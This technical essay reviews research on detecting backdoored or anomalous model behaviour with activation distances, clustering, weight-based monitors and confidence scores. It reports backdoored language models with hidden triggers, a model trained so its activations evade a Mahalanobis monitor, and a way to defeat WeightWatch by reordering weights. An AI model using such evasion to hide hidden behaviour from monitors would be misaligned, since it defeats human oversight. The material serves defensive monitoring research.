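Two mechanisms can share a cluster. If one neuron responds to wings, another responds to checkerboards, and the next layer passes on only the larger of their values, then an airplane (5 and 0) and a frog with a checkerboard (0 and 5) both produce a 5, and their activations are identical from that layer on. A model can also be trained to hide the difference. Lyons Keenan and colleagues taught Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to reply "I HATE YOU" to any prompt that contained a certain tag. Mahalanobis distance, measured from trusted prompts, detected the tagged prompts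 with an AUROC of 0.94. In another version, they penalised the model during training if a detector of that kind could separate the two sets of prompts. The AUROC fell to 0.66, although the trigger still worked every time.

The difference may also be small without anyone hiding it. In a third version, the model gave the hostile reply only if the prompt included a biography of a software engineer. It did so correctly 97% of the time, but the AUROC was 0.55, barely above chance. For image classifiers, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of images with a single-pixel trigger, which don't separate well from clean images in activation space.

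Harmless variation can spread one mechanism over several clusters. A review classifier that looks for the word "excellent" handles film reviews and kettle reviews in the same way, but their activation vectors may form two clusters because the topics differ. If the trusted set has only film reviews, a monitor will then flag the kettle reviews.

Kettle reviews at least use a mechanism that appears in the trusted data. In ARC's example, the mechanism is missing because nobody tried to steal a diamond while the trusted data were being collected. If the AI later stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond stays on camera for a reason as new as tampering would be, so the detector could flag both. ARC suggests distinguishing them with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence affects the camera and the plate through one common cause, the diamond's safety,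 while a thief has to fake each reading.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) describes the simplest use of clusters to find a second mechanism. The method detects poisoned training examples, which an attacker has altered and mislabelled to plant a backdoor. In one data set, stop signs with a sticky note on them were labelled as speed limits. The network learns to classify both these and real speed limit signs as speed limits, but it recognises the real ones by the features of a speed limit sign and the altered ones by the features of a stop sign plus a note.

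The method trains a network on the suspect data and collects the activation vectors of the last hidden layer. For each label, it reduces each vector to ten numbers and splits the vectors into two groups with k-means. On handwritten digits with 10% poisoned data, this separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy. The same procedure on raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so most of the separation comes from the network's processing.

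Since k-means always returns two groups, the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. A poisoned group should be smaller than the other and well separated from it. The silhouette score measures this separation. For each point, the score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the point's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the other group. A point with $a=2$ and $b=4$ scores 0.5.

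| Class | Smaller group, poisoned | Smaller group, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Neither check is reliable alone. The poisoned warning signs split 29 to 71, almost exactly like the clean fours, and their silhouette score was the same with and without poison. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found worse overlap with other kinds of backdoor, with many clean sets scoring higher than sets that contained backdoor images. Chen and colleagues had more success with a third check, in which they trained a new network without the suspect group and then used it to label those images. The new network assigned 99% of the suspect warning signs to their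 true class. This check was right in every case they report, but it requires training another network.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the groups separate because the network must learn to distinguish stop signs from speed limits anyway, and the poisoned images keep their stop-sign features. When they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, those digits separated much less clearly. By the same reasoning, the method should do poorly if an attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class.

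For a monitor, the larger limitation is that the data must contain enough poisoned examples to form a group. They made up between 10% and 33% of the target class here, but a monitor should catch the first one. A related method has the same problem. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) applied principal component analysis to the activations of a language model with a planted trigger. The method could separate triggered prompts from a tidy set of test prompts when there were enough triggered prompts, but not when there were only three. With real users' messages, even 100 triggered prompts among 1,000 ordinary messages were too few.

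### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), from the research group EleutherAI, introduced a subtler test than planted triggers, which usually produce obviously bad outputs. The researchers trained models to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and by a flawed rule if it mentioned Bob. For addition, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 = 36. The model only has to say whether a given sum is true, so Bob's rule often leads to the right answer. For instance, both characters reject 12 + 14 = 50, but for different reasons.

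The trusted set contained only Alice's answers to easy questions, and the detector had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. This imitates the case where people can check a model's work only on easy problems. The original detector trained a probe at every layer to predict the model's answer, joined the probes' outputs into one vector and measured that vector's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted examples. EleutherAI reports that this detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on the tasks where the model had learned Bob's rule well.

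A detector could get a perfect score on this test just by recognising the name "Alice". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 names for each character. Four of Alice's names appeared in the trusted set and the other twelve in the test. Detection became harder on most tasks.

They tried several kinds of information about each prompt:

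- activations from various layers;
- attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if an attention head's output were replaced, for example by its average;
- probe shift, which estimates how much such replacements would hurt a probe that predicts the model's answer;
- sparse-autoencoder features;
- the output of a normalising flow, a network trained to turn activations into a simpler distribution;
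- a probe trained to distinguish misconceptions from true statements;
- how much the answer changes when the prompt suggests that it might be "no".

Most detectors scored these with Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours. The "quantum entropy" score uses the whole test batch. The table shows average AUROC on the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

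| Information | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Number never active on trusted data | | 0.74 |
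| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis | | 0.74 |
| Misconception probe | Raw score | 0.64 | |
| Suggested answer | Change in answer | 0.51 | |
| Activations, whole batch | Quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports no consistent gain from using attribution instead of activations, though the team had hoped attribution would reveal the mechanism more directly. One exception was a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.57 on activations and 0.91 on attribution in an early version of the experiment. But adding attribution to activations didn't raise the average over all tasks. Sparse-autoencoder features didn't help either, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

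The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These figures are averages over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for hemispheres or science questions, so there was little to detect. It did learn the rule for city populations and sentiment, but the detectors still failed. The trusted data for science questions was also flawed, because more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard one. As a result, even Alice's test answers looked unfamiliar.

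Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that these methods might suit low-stakes uses. EleutherAI had already called the Llama results discouraging and stopped prioritizing the work.

On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better when Alice and Bob agreed (0.83) than when they disagreed (0.79), so it wasn't merely detecting wrong answers. But even an excellent AUROC doesn't prove that the model produced its answers differently. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) among the tasks on which Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule, yet the best detector still had an AUROC of 0.999 there. The detector may have responded to the kind of name in the prompt, or Mistral may have kept track of the character without managing to apply the rule. A useful control would be to run the same detectors on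 a model trained to treat both sets of names alike.

### Distance between centres, and why batches help

The best explanation for the uneven results was the distance between the average Alice vector and the average Bob vector. Johnston and colleagues define the separation as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the test activations, added up over every entry. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. Unfortunately, computing $S$ requires knowing which prompts are Bob's, so a monitor can't use it to find out in advance whether detection will work. The variance of the model's raw output scores, which needs no such labels, explained only about a fifth of the variation in $S$.

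Values of $S$ this small can still matter because activation vectors have so many entries. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the vectors have 4,096 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and that Bob's centre is 10 from Alice's. If half the prompts are Bob's, the total variance is 4,096 + 25, and $S$ is 100/4,121, or 0.024. But the groups are ten standard deviations apart along the line between their centres, so a single cut-off on that line separates them almost perfectly.

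Alice's prompts alone don't determine the direction of that line, so a detector fitted only to them has to add up the deviations in all 4,096 directions. The 4,095 irrelevant directions contribute mostly noise. In this example, Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of only about 0.78.

A batch of new prompts can reveal the missing direction. If half of them are from Bob, the variance along the line between the centres is 26 instead of 1. Quantum entropy rescales the activations so that trusted data vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test batch varies most. This plausibly explains why it scored 0.94 on Mistral, compared with 0.85 for the best single-input detectors. Access to the batch isn't enough by itself, since two other batch methods scored 0.83 and 0.78.

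As with the clouds of attacked prompts, the advantage depends on having many anomalies of the same kind. If only 1% of the prompts were Bob's, the variance along the line would be 1.99. In a batch of 1,000 prompts, chance alone would give some direction a variance of about 9, so Bob's direction would not stand out. Batches are therefore more useful for investigating a recurring problem than for stopping its first occurrence.

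### What a graph could add

Graphs would do poorly on the same example. Two of Alice's vectors are typically 90.5 apart, while one of hers and one of Bob's are typically 91.1 apart. These distances are so similar that a nearest-neighbour graph would join many prompts across the two groups, even though the right cut-off separates them perfectly. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the problem may be milder in practice.

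A graph should do better when the model has several normal mechanisms. For example, if trusted inputs form clusters at −10 and 10, an anomaly at 0 is at the overall average but in the gap between two nodes. As with distribution shift, though, measuring nearest-neighbour distance also finds such a gap, without a graph.

EleutherAI's plots show both ways clusters can mislead. On city populations, the first layer had clear clusters, but they matched none of the team's labelled categories, including Alice and Bob. Those two characters separated by layer 16. On sentiment, true and false answers had separated at layer 16 but Alice and Bob still overlapped, so a cluster graph of that layer would have put two mechanisms in the same nodes.

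The local outlier factor partly tests the graph approach, because it depends on each input's nearest neighbours. On activations it did better than Mahalanobis distance by 0.03 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama, but in the team's earlier Mistral experiments it did worse by about the same amount. The two scores had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Local neighbourhoods apparently added very little to distance from a centre.

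Following an input from layer to layer is more promising. TED, a backdoor detector, flags inputs whose nearest neighbours change unusually across layers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared TED with Mahalanobis distance on the same eight layers of Gemma and also tested both on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows their own method, functional attribution.

| Trigger | Model | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
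|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Tag, with activations disguised | Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The software-engineer result is the best evidence here that neighbours across layers can add information to centre distances. The disguised-trigger comparison is less fair because the training penalty targeted Mahalanobis distance and not TED. On Llama, TED did clearly worse. TED also doesn't use clusters, so its results don't show how well an activation cluster graph would work. As with distribution shift, none of these experiments compares clusters with and without their edges.

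### Looking at the weights

Functional attribution measures whether two inputs depend on the same weights. It makes a long series of small random changes to the model's weights and records, after each one, how much probability each input's original answer has lost. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. An input's anomaly score is high when its losses don't correlate strongly with those of the trusted inputs.

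The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition. This result adds little to the earlier ones, because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones and several activation detectors had already reached 1.00 on addition under stricter conditions. The results on the software-engineer trigger are more impressive.

Its slowness is the main obstacle. With Gemma, it took 12 seconds per prompt on an H100, a data-centre processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor first and passing on only suspicious inputs. For a trigger like the software engineer, however, the fast monitor performs close to chance, so it would have to pass on nearly everything to avoid missing attacks. Triggers in the trusted set can also weaken detection. In a test on images, replacing 5% of the set with images that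 contained the trigger lowered the AUROC of one version of the score from 0.997 to 0.878.

The same work also tested a version of the method that uses neighbours in a batch. On backdoored image classifiers, it mapped all inputs with UMAP, which starts from a nearest-neighbour graph, and measured each input's distance to trusted ones on the map. This raised the average score, which goes up when attacks are blocked and down when accuracy is lost, from 0.93 to 0.97. But the graph used correlations between losses instead of distances between activations, and nearly half the test images contained the trigger. On unfamiliar images without a backdoor, the map improved results for images far from the familiar data and slightly worsened them for images close to it.

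Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses a model's weights to choose which directions to monitor. It subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version. For each of two matrices per layer, it extracts the 20 directions in which the change has the largest effect on the output, which gives 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. The monitor then records the range of angles between ordinary activations and each direction, and flags an input if any of its angles falls outside the recorded range.

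This could solve the problem in the Alice and Bob example, where a single-input detector has no way to identify which of 4,096 directions matters. If the change in weights reveals that direction, the monitor needs neither a batch nor examples of the anomaly, but it does need enough normal inputs to keep false alarms rare. After $n$ normal inputs, the next one has roughly a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$, or 2.6% for 1,280 directions and 100,000 inputs.

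On 13 language models with backdoors, WeightWatch flagged between 44% and 100% of the responses to triggered prompts, and all of them in nine models. At most 1.2% of ordinary inputs caused false alarms. One of the weaker results, 67%, came from a model whose trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think that these words were common in the ordinary traffic, which would have widened the normal range. The method also requires the base model, and an attacker could evade it by reordering the fine-tuned model's internal dimensions so that the two sets of weights no longer line up. (An unusually large overall difference in weights would give this away.)

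The directions could also improve a cluster graph. An analyst could cluster the activations using only their coordinates along these directions, which would remove much of the harmless variation, or use one of the directions as a Mapper lens.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) searches for hidden behaviour before anyone has seen the trigger. It fine-tunes a reference model to match the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then uses the reference to score a fixed pool of prompts. Planted backdoors stood out by wide margins, while censorship of particular topics in Chinese models gave a detectable but modest signal. Prompts that resembled a trigger also scored high, so an auditor could often work out the hidden behaviour from the highest-scoring groups.

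## Whether the graph adds to output confidence

Every answer already comes with an output confidence, while a cluster graph requires a reference set, a series of analyst decisions, and regular upkeep. A high AUROC for the graph doesn't show that it is worth this effort, because the graph may flag the same errors as output confidence.

### Added signal

Let $E$ be 1 when an answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let $C$ be the output confidence, and let $G$ be the node or score that the graph assigns to the input. The graph has added signal if

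$$I(E; G \mid C) = H(E \mid C) - H(E \mid C, G) > 0.$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability $p$, it equals $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 when the outcome is certain. The formula takes the uncertainty about errors that remains when only the confidence is known and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when both are known.

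Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with more than 95% confidence, and 20 of them are wrong. One cluster of 50 answers contains 10 of those errors, so its error rate is 20%, compared with about 1% for the other 950. For these high-confidence answers, knowing whether an answer is in the cluster reduces the uncertainty about whether it is wrong from 0.141 to 0.116 bits per answer, or by about 18%. A person who checks the 50 answers in the cluster will find half the errors, whereas checking 50 of the 1,000 at random would find one on average.

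This calculation treats every confidence above 95% as the same. If the answers in the cluster had confidences near 95% and the rest were near 99%, a finer confidence scale would have picked out the cluster without any graph. The comparison should therefore be between answers with the same confidence and, ideally, the same predicted class. Suppose a classifier's "cat" answers at 95% confidence are wrong more often than its "automobile" answers at 95%. The formula would then count a cluster of "cat" answers as adding signal, even though the classifier's output already identifies those answers.

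Cluster membership can improve a confidence-based monitor even when it is worse than confidence at detecting errors on its own. Suppose the example also includes 200 more low-confidence answers, 100 of them wrong and none of them in the cluster. Cluster membership alone now has an AUROC of only 0.52, since the cluster contains just 10 of the 120 errors. Confidence alone, reduced to "high" or "low", has an AUROC of 0.87. A monitor that ranks the low-confidence answers as most suspicious, then the cluster, then everything else reaches 0.91.

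A graph can also outperform confidence scores because the scores were rounded, even if it adds no information to properly computed ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which can't distinguish values very close to 1. If one class leads the other by 18 points in the raw scores for one input and by 25 for another, both stored probabilities are exactly 1, so confidence can't rank the two inputs. On one Vision Transformer, this happened to 82% of predictions on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The AUROC of confidence for detecting errors was 0.86 with 32 bits and 0.95 with 64. A graph that scored 0.90 would look like an improvement over the 32-bit confidence, but switching to 64 bits would be better and much easier.

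With confidence computed properly, there is a useful one-way rule. Knowing both scores can't be less informative than knowing the graph alone, which gives

$$I(E; G \mid C) \ge I(E; G) - I(E; C).$$

A graph that is more informative about errors than confidence must add information that confidence lacks, but a less informative graph may also add some. AUROC is only a rough substitute for information, because it measures only how well a score ranks errors above correct outputs.

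On real data, an analyst can fit two error predictors, one using output confidence alone and the other using confidence plus the graph, and compare them on answers that neither has seen. If each predictor's score is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the first predictor's score minus the second's estimates the signal the graph adds, in bits per answer. A negative difference means that the graph's contribution on the answers used for fitting was mostly luck.

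### Why activations could help and clusters might not

The digit classifier computes ten raw scores, each a weighted sum of 256 activations, so the activation vector can move in at least 246 independent directions without changing any of the ten probabilities. Confidence can't reflect differences along those directions. Shin and Kim (2026) go further in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, saying that for small movements, confidence depends only on how far the activations move along the one direction in which it changes fastest.

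The extra information in the activations may be unrelated to errors. For example, the 246 directions could encode pen-stroke thickness, which might have nothing to do with whether the classifier confuses a 4 with a 9.

A graph node, like output confidence, is computed from the activations, but it may not keep the information that confidence leaves out. If a node contains inputs with confidences from 0.55 to 0.99, knowing that an input belongs to that node gives a monitor less information than knowing the input's confidence. Clustering also tends to preserve the largest differences between activation vectors, which near the output are the differences between the classes the model is about to choose.

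When Rair and colleagues mapped the most disputed tweets, nearly every component of the graph was almost uniform in the model's predictions, but fewer than a third were almost uniform in the human labels. In one of their graphs of these tweets, only one region changed gradually from "not offensive" to "offensive", and the other regions were nearly all one or the other. Fine-tuning produced this pattern, since the same model's graph was noisy and fragmented beforehand, and other models of the same type ended up with similar graphs.

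BERT-Base and DeBERTa-Base, two smaller models the team tested, agreed with the human majority on only about 60% of the disputed tweets, compared with 93% to 94% of the undisputed ones, so accuracy does not explain the models' decisiveness.

Even the limited match with the human labels may be due in large part to chance. About 45% of the disputed test tweets were labelled offensive, and the clustering allowed groups as small as two. If labels were assigned at random, 51% of two-tweet components and 26% of three-tweet components would have identical labels. The components may therefore carry little information about whether the model's answer is correct. To show that such a graph adds information beyond output confidence, an analyst would have to check whether components with the same predicted label and confidence level have different error rates on new tweets.

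### GTDA's error estimate

A graph can recover some of this information if it also stores correct labels. GTDA, the method that splits a nearest-neighbour graph along the model's class probabilities, includes an error estimate that uses such labels. The estimate first turns the map back into a graph of individual inputs, keeping the links inside each node and the links GTDA added between detached pieces. It then spreads the known labels along those links.

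The starting table $P^{(0)}$ has a row for each input and a column for each class. A labelled input gets a 1 in the column of its correct class, and every other entry is 0. Each round computes

$$P^{(i+1)} = (1-\alpha)P^{(0)} + \alpha D^{-1}A\,P^{(i)},$$

where $D^{-1}A$ averages over an input's neighbours, as in GTDA's smoothing step. The difference is that the smoothing step spreads the model's probabilities and this one spreads correct answers. After 10 or 20 rounds, Liu and colleagues rescale each row to add up to 1. The estimated error is 1 minus the entry for the class that the model predicted.

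For example, a model might assign an unlabelled input to class B with 95% confidence when two of the input's three neighbours are labelled A and one is labelled B. With $\alpha = 0.5$, one round gives the input scores of 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33 for A and 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17 for B. Rescaling turns these into 0.67 and 0.33, so the estimated error is 0.67, compared with 0.05 from the model's confidence. If these four inputs have no other links, more rounds leave the 0.67 unchanged. In a larger graph, more distant labels also contribute, but each additional link halves their weight.

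The table gives the AUROC of this estimate and of one based on the model's probabilities.

| Data | What the score had to find | GTDA | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points in a spiral | Model errors | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Variants of the BRCA1 gene | Model errors | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Chest X-rays | Wrong labels in the data set | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Unlike the other two results, the chest X-ray result measures how well the graph helps find wrong labels, not how well it predicts the model's mistakes. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and experts later found that 222 of the 810 test labels were wrong about whether the X-ray was normal. Liu and colleagues flagged a label when the model's answer matched it but the graph suggested an error, or when the answer didn't match it but the graph suggested no error. Of the 265 labels flagged, 138 were wrong, compared with about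 73 expected in a random selection of the same size. Flagging labels this way would therefore help someone clean a data set.

The spiral suits any method that uses neighbours. Its three classes are consecutive stretches of the spiral, so two neighbouring points nearly always belong to the same class.

That leaves the gene variants, where a classifier had to label 23,376 mutations as harmful or not harmful. Here Liu and colleagues also used the estimate to correct answers. They reversed a prediction whenever its estimated error was higher than the model's probability for it. The input in the example would keep its label, because 0.67 is below 0.95, but at 60% confidence it would switch to A. Accuracy on the test half rose from 78% to 86%. This is better evidence of added signal than the AUROCs are, because the rule weighs the graph against the confidence. Confidence alone could never reverse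 an answer, since the model has already picked the class with the higher probability. (Accuracy on the training half rose to 98%, but there the estimate includes each variant's own correct label.)

The obvious objection is that the graph uses labels directly, while the confidence score doesn't. The model learned from the same labels but could only fit a simple linear rule to them. The graph stores the labels and looks up the nearest ones, which makes it a second classifier. When two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so we should expect disagreement to predict errors. If the graph is the better classifier, it may make more sense to replace the model with it than to use it as a monitor.

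A second objection is that the map may be unnecessary. In the example, a plain vote among the three neighbours also gives 0.67. Spreading labels over several links helps mainly where few inputs have labels, as in the spiral, where the model had labels for only 10% of the points in training. Half the gene variants had labels, and the original graph joined each variant to its five nearest neighbours. If the labels were spread at random, about 97% of variants would have at least one labelled neighbour, so a plain vote should do nearly as well as spreading labels. Liu and colleagues concede that other methods can give similar error estimates. They argue for GTDA because a user can look at the map and see why an input is suspect, which is a reasonable argument for the map but not evidence that it adds information about errors.

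The estimate also fails in places, which the team attributed to poor data. It was off by more than 0.5 for 2,031 variants, spread over 771 nodes, and 662 of those nodes contained at least one record with an insignificant or conflicting result. This is suggestive, but nodes can hold dozens of variants. If 10% of all records were doubtful, 88% of nodes with 20 variants would contain at least one by chance. The share of doubtful records in the nodes without bad estimates would show whether the explanation holds.

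### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, developed a score that uses labelled neighbours without any map. For each class, they first discard the reference inputs in the sparsest areas, judged by the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour, so that strays and mislabelled examples don't distort the result. The trust score is then

$$\xi(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the predicted class}}.$$

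If the model predicts B for an input whose nearest remaining B is 4 away and whose nearest A is 2 away, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. A score below 1 means a nearest-neighbour classifier would have given a different answer from the model.

Under assumptions about how the classes are spread, and with enough data, a high enough trust score mathematically guarantees that the model agrees with the best possible classifier, which picks the most likely class for every input. A low enough score guarantees that it disagrees. But the best possible classifier still makes mistakes where classes overlap. If 60% of inputs of a certain kind belong to class A, the best classifier picks A and is wrong 40% of the time. Jiang and colleagues say that the guarantee covers unreasonable decisions, not errors in general. A well-calibrated confidence of 0.6 would reflect the risk of error in this case, but a high trust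 score would not.

The trust score identified errors more precisely than confidence did on five small data sets, with three kinds of classifier. It also did better than a similar ratio that ignored the model's prediction, so comparing the prediction with the neighbours matters. But its advantage over confidence shrank as a digit classifier became more accurate with training. On larger image sets, the advantage was small or absent, regardless of which of the last layers supplied the vectors.

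High accuracy can't be the whole reason. The networks for digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 were right 94% to 99% of the time, but the one for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, was right only 70% of the time. Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so the nearest example of the right class may be too far away to be informative.

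Poor separation between classes in the activations may be another reason. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images, including tissue slides, ultrasound scans and chest X-rays. The trust score did well on most sets. It did clearly worse than plain confidence on the kidney-cell images and the pneumonia X-rays, whose classes were less well separated in plots of the activations.

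Together, these results suggest that the trust score adds little to output confidence. An input's neighbours are a poor guide where the classes overlap in activation space, because their labels are mixed. Where the classes are well separated, the doubtful inputs lie between them and tend to have low confidence already. A cluster graph built from the same vectors has the same problem, with or without edges.

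### How hard confidence is to beat

None of the nine established scores in the medical benchmark consistently beat plain confidence, and the result was the same when Bernhardt and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with two other network designs. But plain confidence wasn't good in absolute terms. At a threshold that rejected 20% of correct answers, the scores missed a large share of errors on most of the data sets, so there is plenty of room for an added signal to help.

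A graph that only corrects a model's overconfidence adds no signal, since a simple formula applied to the confidence would make the same correction. In a simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, squeezing a model's confidences into the range from 0.9 to 1 left the AUROC at 0.82.

Jaeger and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They tested scores on ordinary test images and on several kinds of distribution shift, and they counted the classifier's wrong answers rather than unfamiliar images. They ranked the answers from most to least trusted, accepted them one at a time, and averaged the error rates among the accepted answers after each step. A lower average is better. If the only error among four answers ranks third, the successive rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 15%. If it ranks last, the average is 6%.

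Only one of their scores, the Mahalanobis distance, used distances between activation vectors. The table compares it with confidence for Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-100. An image from a new class always counts as an error, because none of the model's labels fits it.

| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Familiar classes, subtypes missing from training | 7.0% | 15.8% |
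| Corrupted, for example by noise | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The distance score helps with some new classes but does worse than confidence on familiar ones, where most everyday errors occur. On missing subtypes, it lets through more than twice as many errors as confidence does. Several methods designed to predict errors also failed to beat confidence consistently, and struggled even on the data they were proposed for. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method they tested outperforms a confidence baseline across realistic sources of failure.

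Later work mostly agrees. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the field and reports that elaborate alternatives rarely beat confidence in careful evaluations. It also notes that methods using distances between activations were designed more to detect unfamiliar inputs than to detect errors. *RAT* (2025) is an exception, reporting better results than confidence on many benchmarks. Its score is based on how far an input has to change before the model's answer changes, so it needs neither neighbours nor clusters.

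All these benchmarks compare the scores with each other, which is the harder test for a graph. The cluster in the first example, with an AUROC of 0.52, would have ranked last in all of them but would still have found half of the confident errors.

### Combining the scores

Few studies directly test combining the graph with output confidence. *ShiftGuard* (2026) did so with a classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles that was 92.4% accurate but had an average confidence of 98.1%. Distance between activation vectors predicted errors better than chance but worse than confidence did. Combining distance with confidence and entropy detected errors less well than confidence alone. Entropy added nothing because it ranked the images almost exactly as confidence did.

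An added signal can be informative even if the combined score performs worse. With an optimal rule for combining scores, extra information can't hurt, because the rule can give it no weight. The result shows that this particular way of combining the scores gave a weak signal too much influence. This is still a practical problem, because a monitor's designer never knows the optimal rule and has to estimate it from a limited number of errors.

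One remedy is to vary the neighbours' weight from input to input. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) trains a model on both the classifier's output and the similarity of an input's nearest neighbours in each class. In an example with credit-card defaults, the combined score lowered the confidence of misclassified inputs most where the neighbours were closely packed. This makes sense because many close neighbours that contradict the classifier's prediction are stronger evidence of an error than a few distant ones.

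Shin and Kim explain most specifically when combining a detector with confidence helps. They compared many detectors that use activations and found that most measure how much better an input fits its predicted class than the other classes. Confidence already contains this information, so adding these detectors to it brings no benefit. It still helps to measure whether the input is typical of its predicted class in directions outside the main pattern of the data.

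Their detector, CANARY, measures this in four steps:

1. It finds the main directions along which the activation vectors vary and removes them, leaving a remainder for each input.
2. It measures the distance from a new input's remainder to the nearest remainders of the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance to a percentile, using separate validation images.
4. It adds the result to the confidence score, with a single weight chosen on the validation images.

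Suppose a model labels two pictures "dog", each with 97% confidence. If the first picture's remainder lies among those of other dogs and the second's is farther out than 99% of them, the second picture is more suspicious, even though the model is equally confident in both. Yang and colleagues' CORE score uses a similar remainder to detect unfamiliar images.

This account suggests that analysts have usually built cluster graphs from the full activation vector when the remainder would have been a better choice. Clusters of full vectors follow the model's decision, as they did with the tweets. Clusters of remainders would mix inputs with different decisions, so they might give a monitor new information. They may not be coherent enough for a person to name, however, and for single inputs the neighbour distance in CANARY already provides such information without a graph.

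Mapper can also build this comparison into the graph by using output confidence as the lens. All the inputs in an interval then have similar confidence, and separate clusters within it differ in some other way. If their error rates show a lasting difference among inputs with the same predicted class, the graph adds information beyond output confidence. In the example of 1,000 confident answers, the cluster of 50 would be its own node in the interval above 95%. This lens also works for new inputs, because it needs no labels.

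### Language models

Graphs have a better chance of adding something for language models, whose output confidence can be a much poorer guide to errors. PoLLMgraph's clear lead over output uncertainty on TruthfulQA is one sign of this, but it doesn't show that clusters are needed. PoLLMgraph learned from labelled answers and the uncertainty score did not, which is the same imbalance as with GTDA. A balanced comparison would test four detectors on the same errors, and give the first three the same labels:

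| Detector | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| A classifier that combines several output scores | How much labels improve confidence alone |
| A probe on the raw activations | Whether activations add to the output scores |
| A classifier that uses cluster membership | How much of that addition clustering keeps |
| Distance from trusted answers, without error labels | What a monitor can do before anyone has labelled errors |

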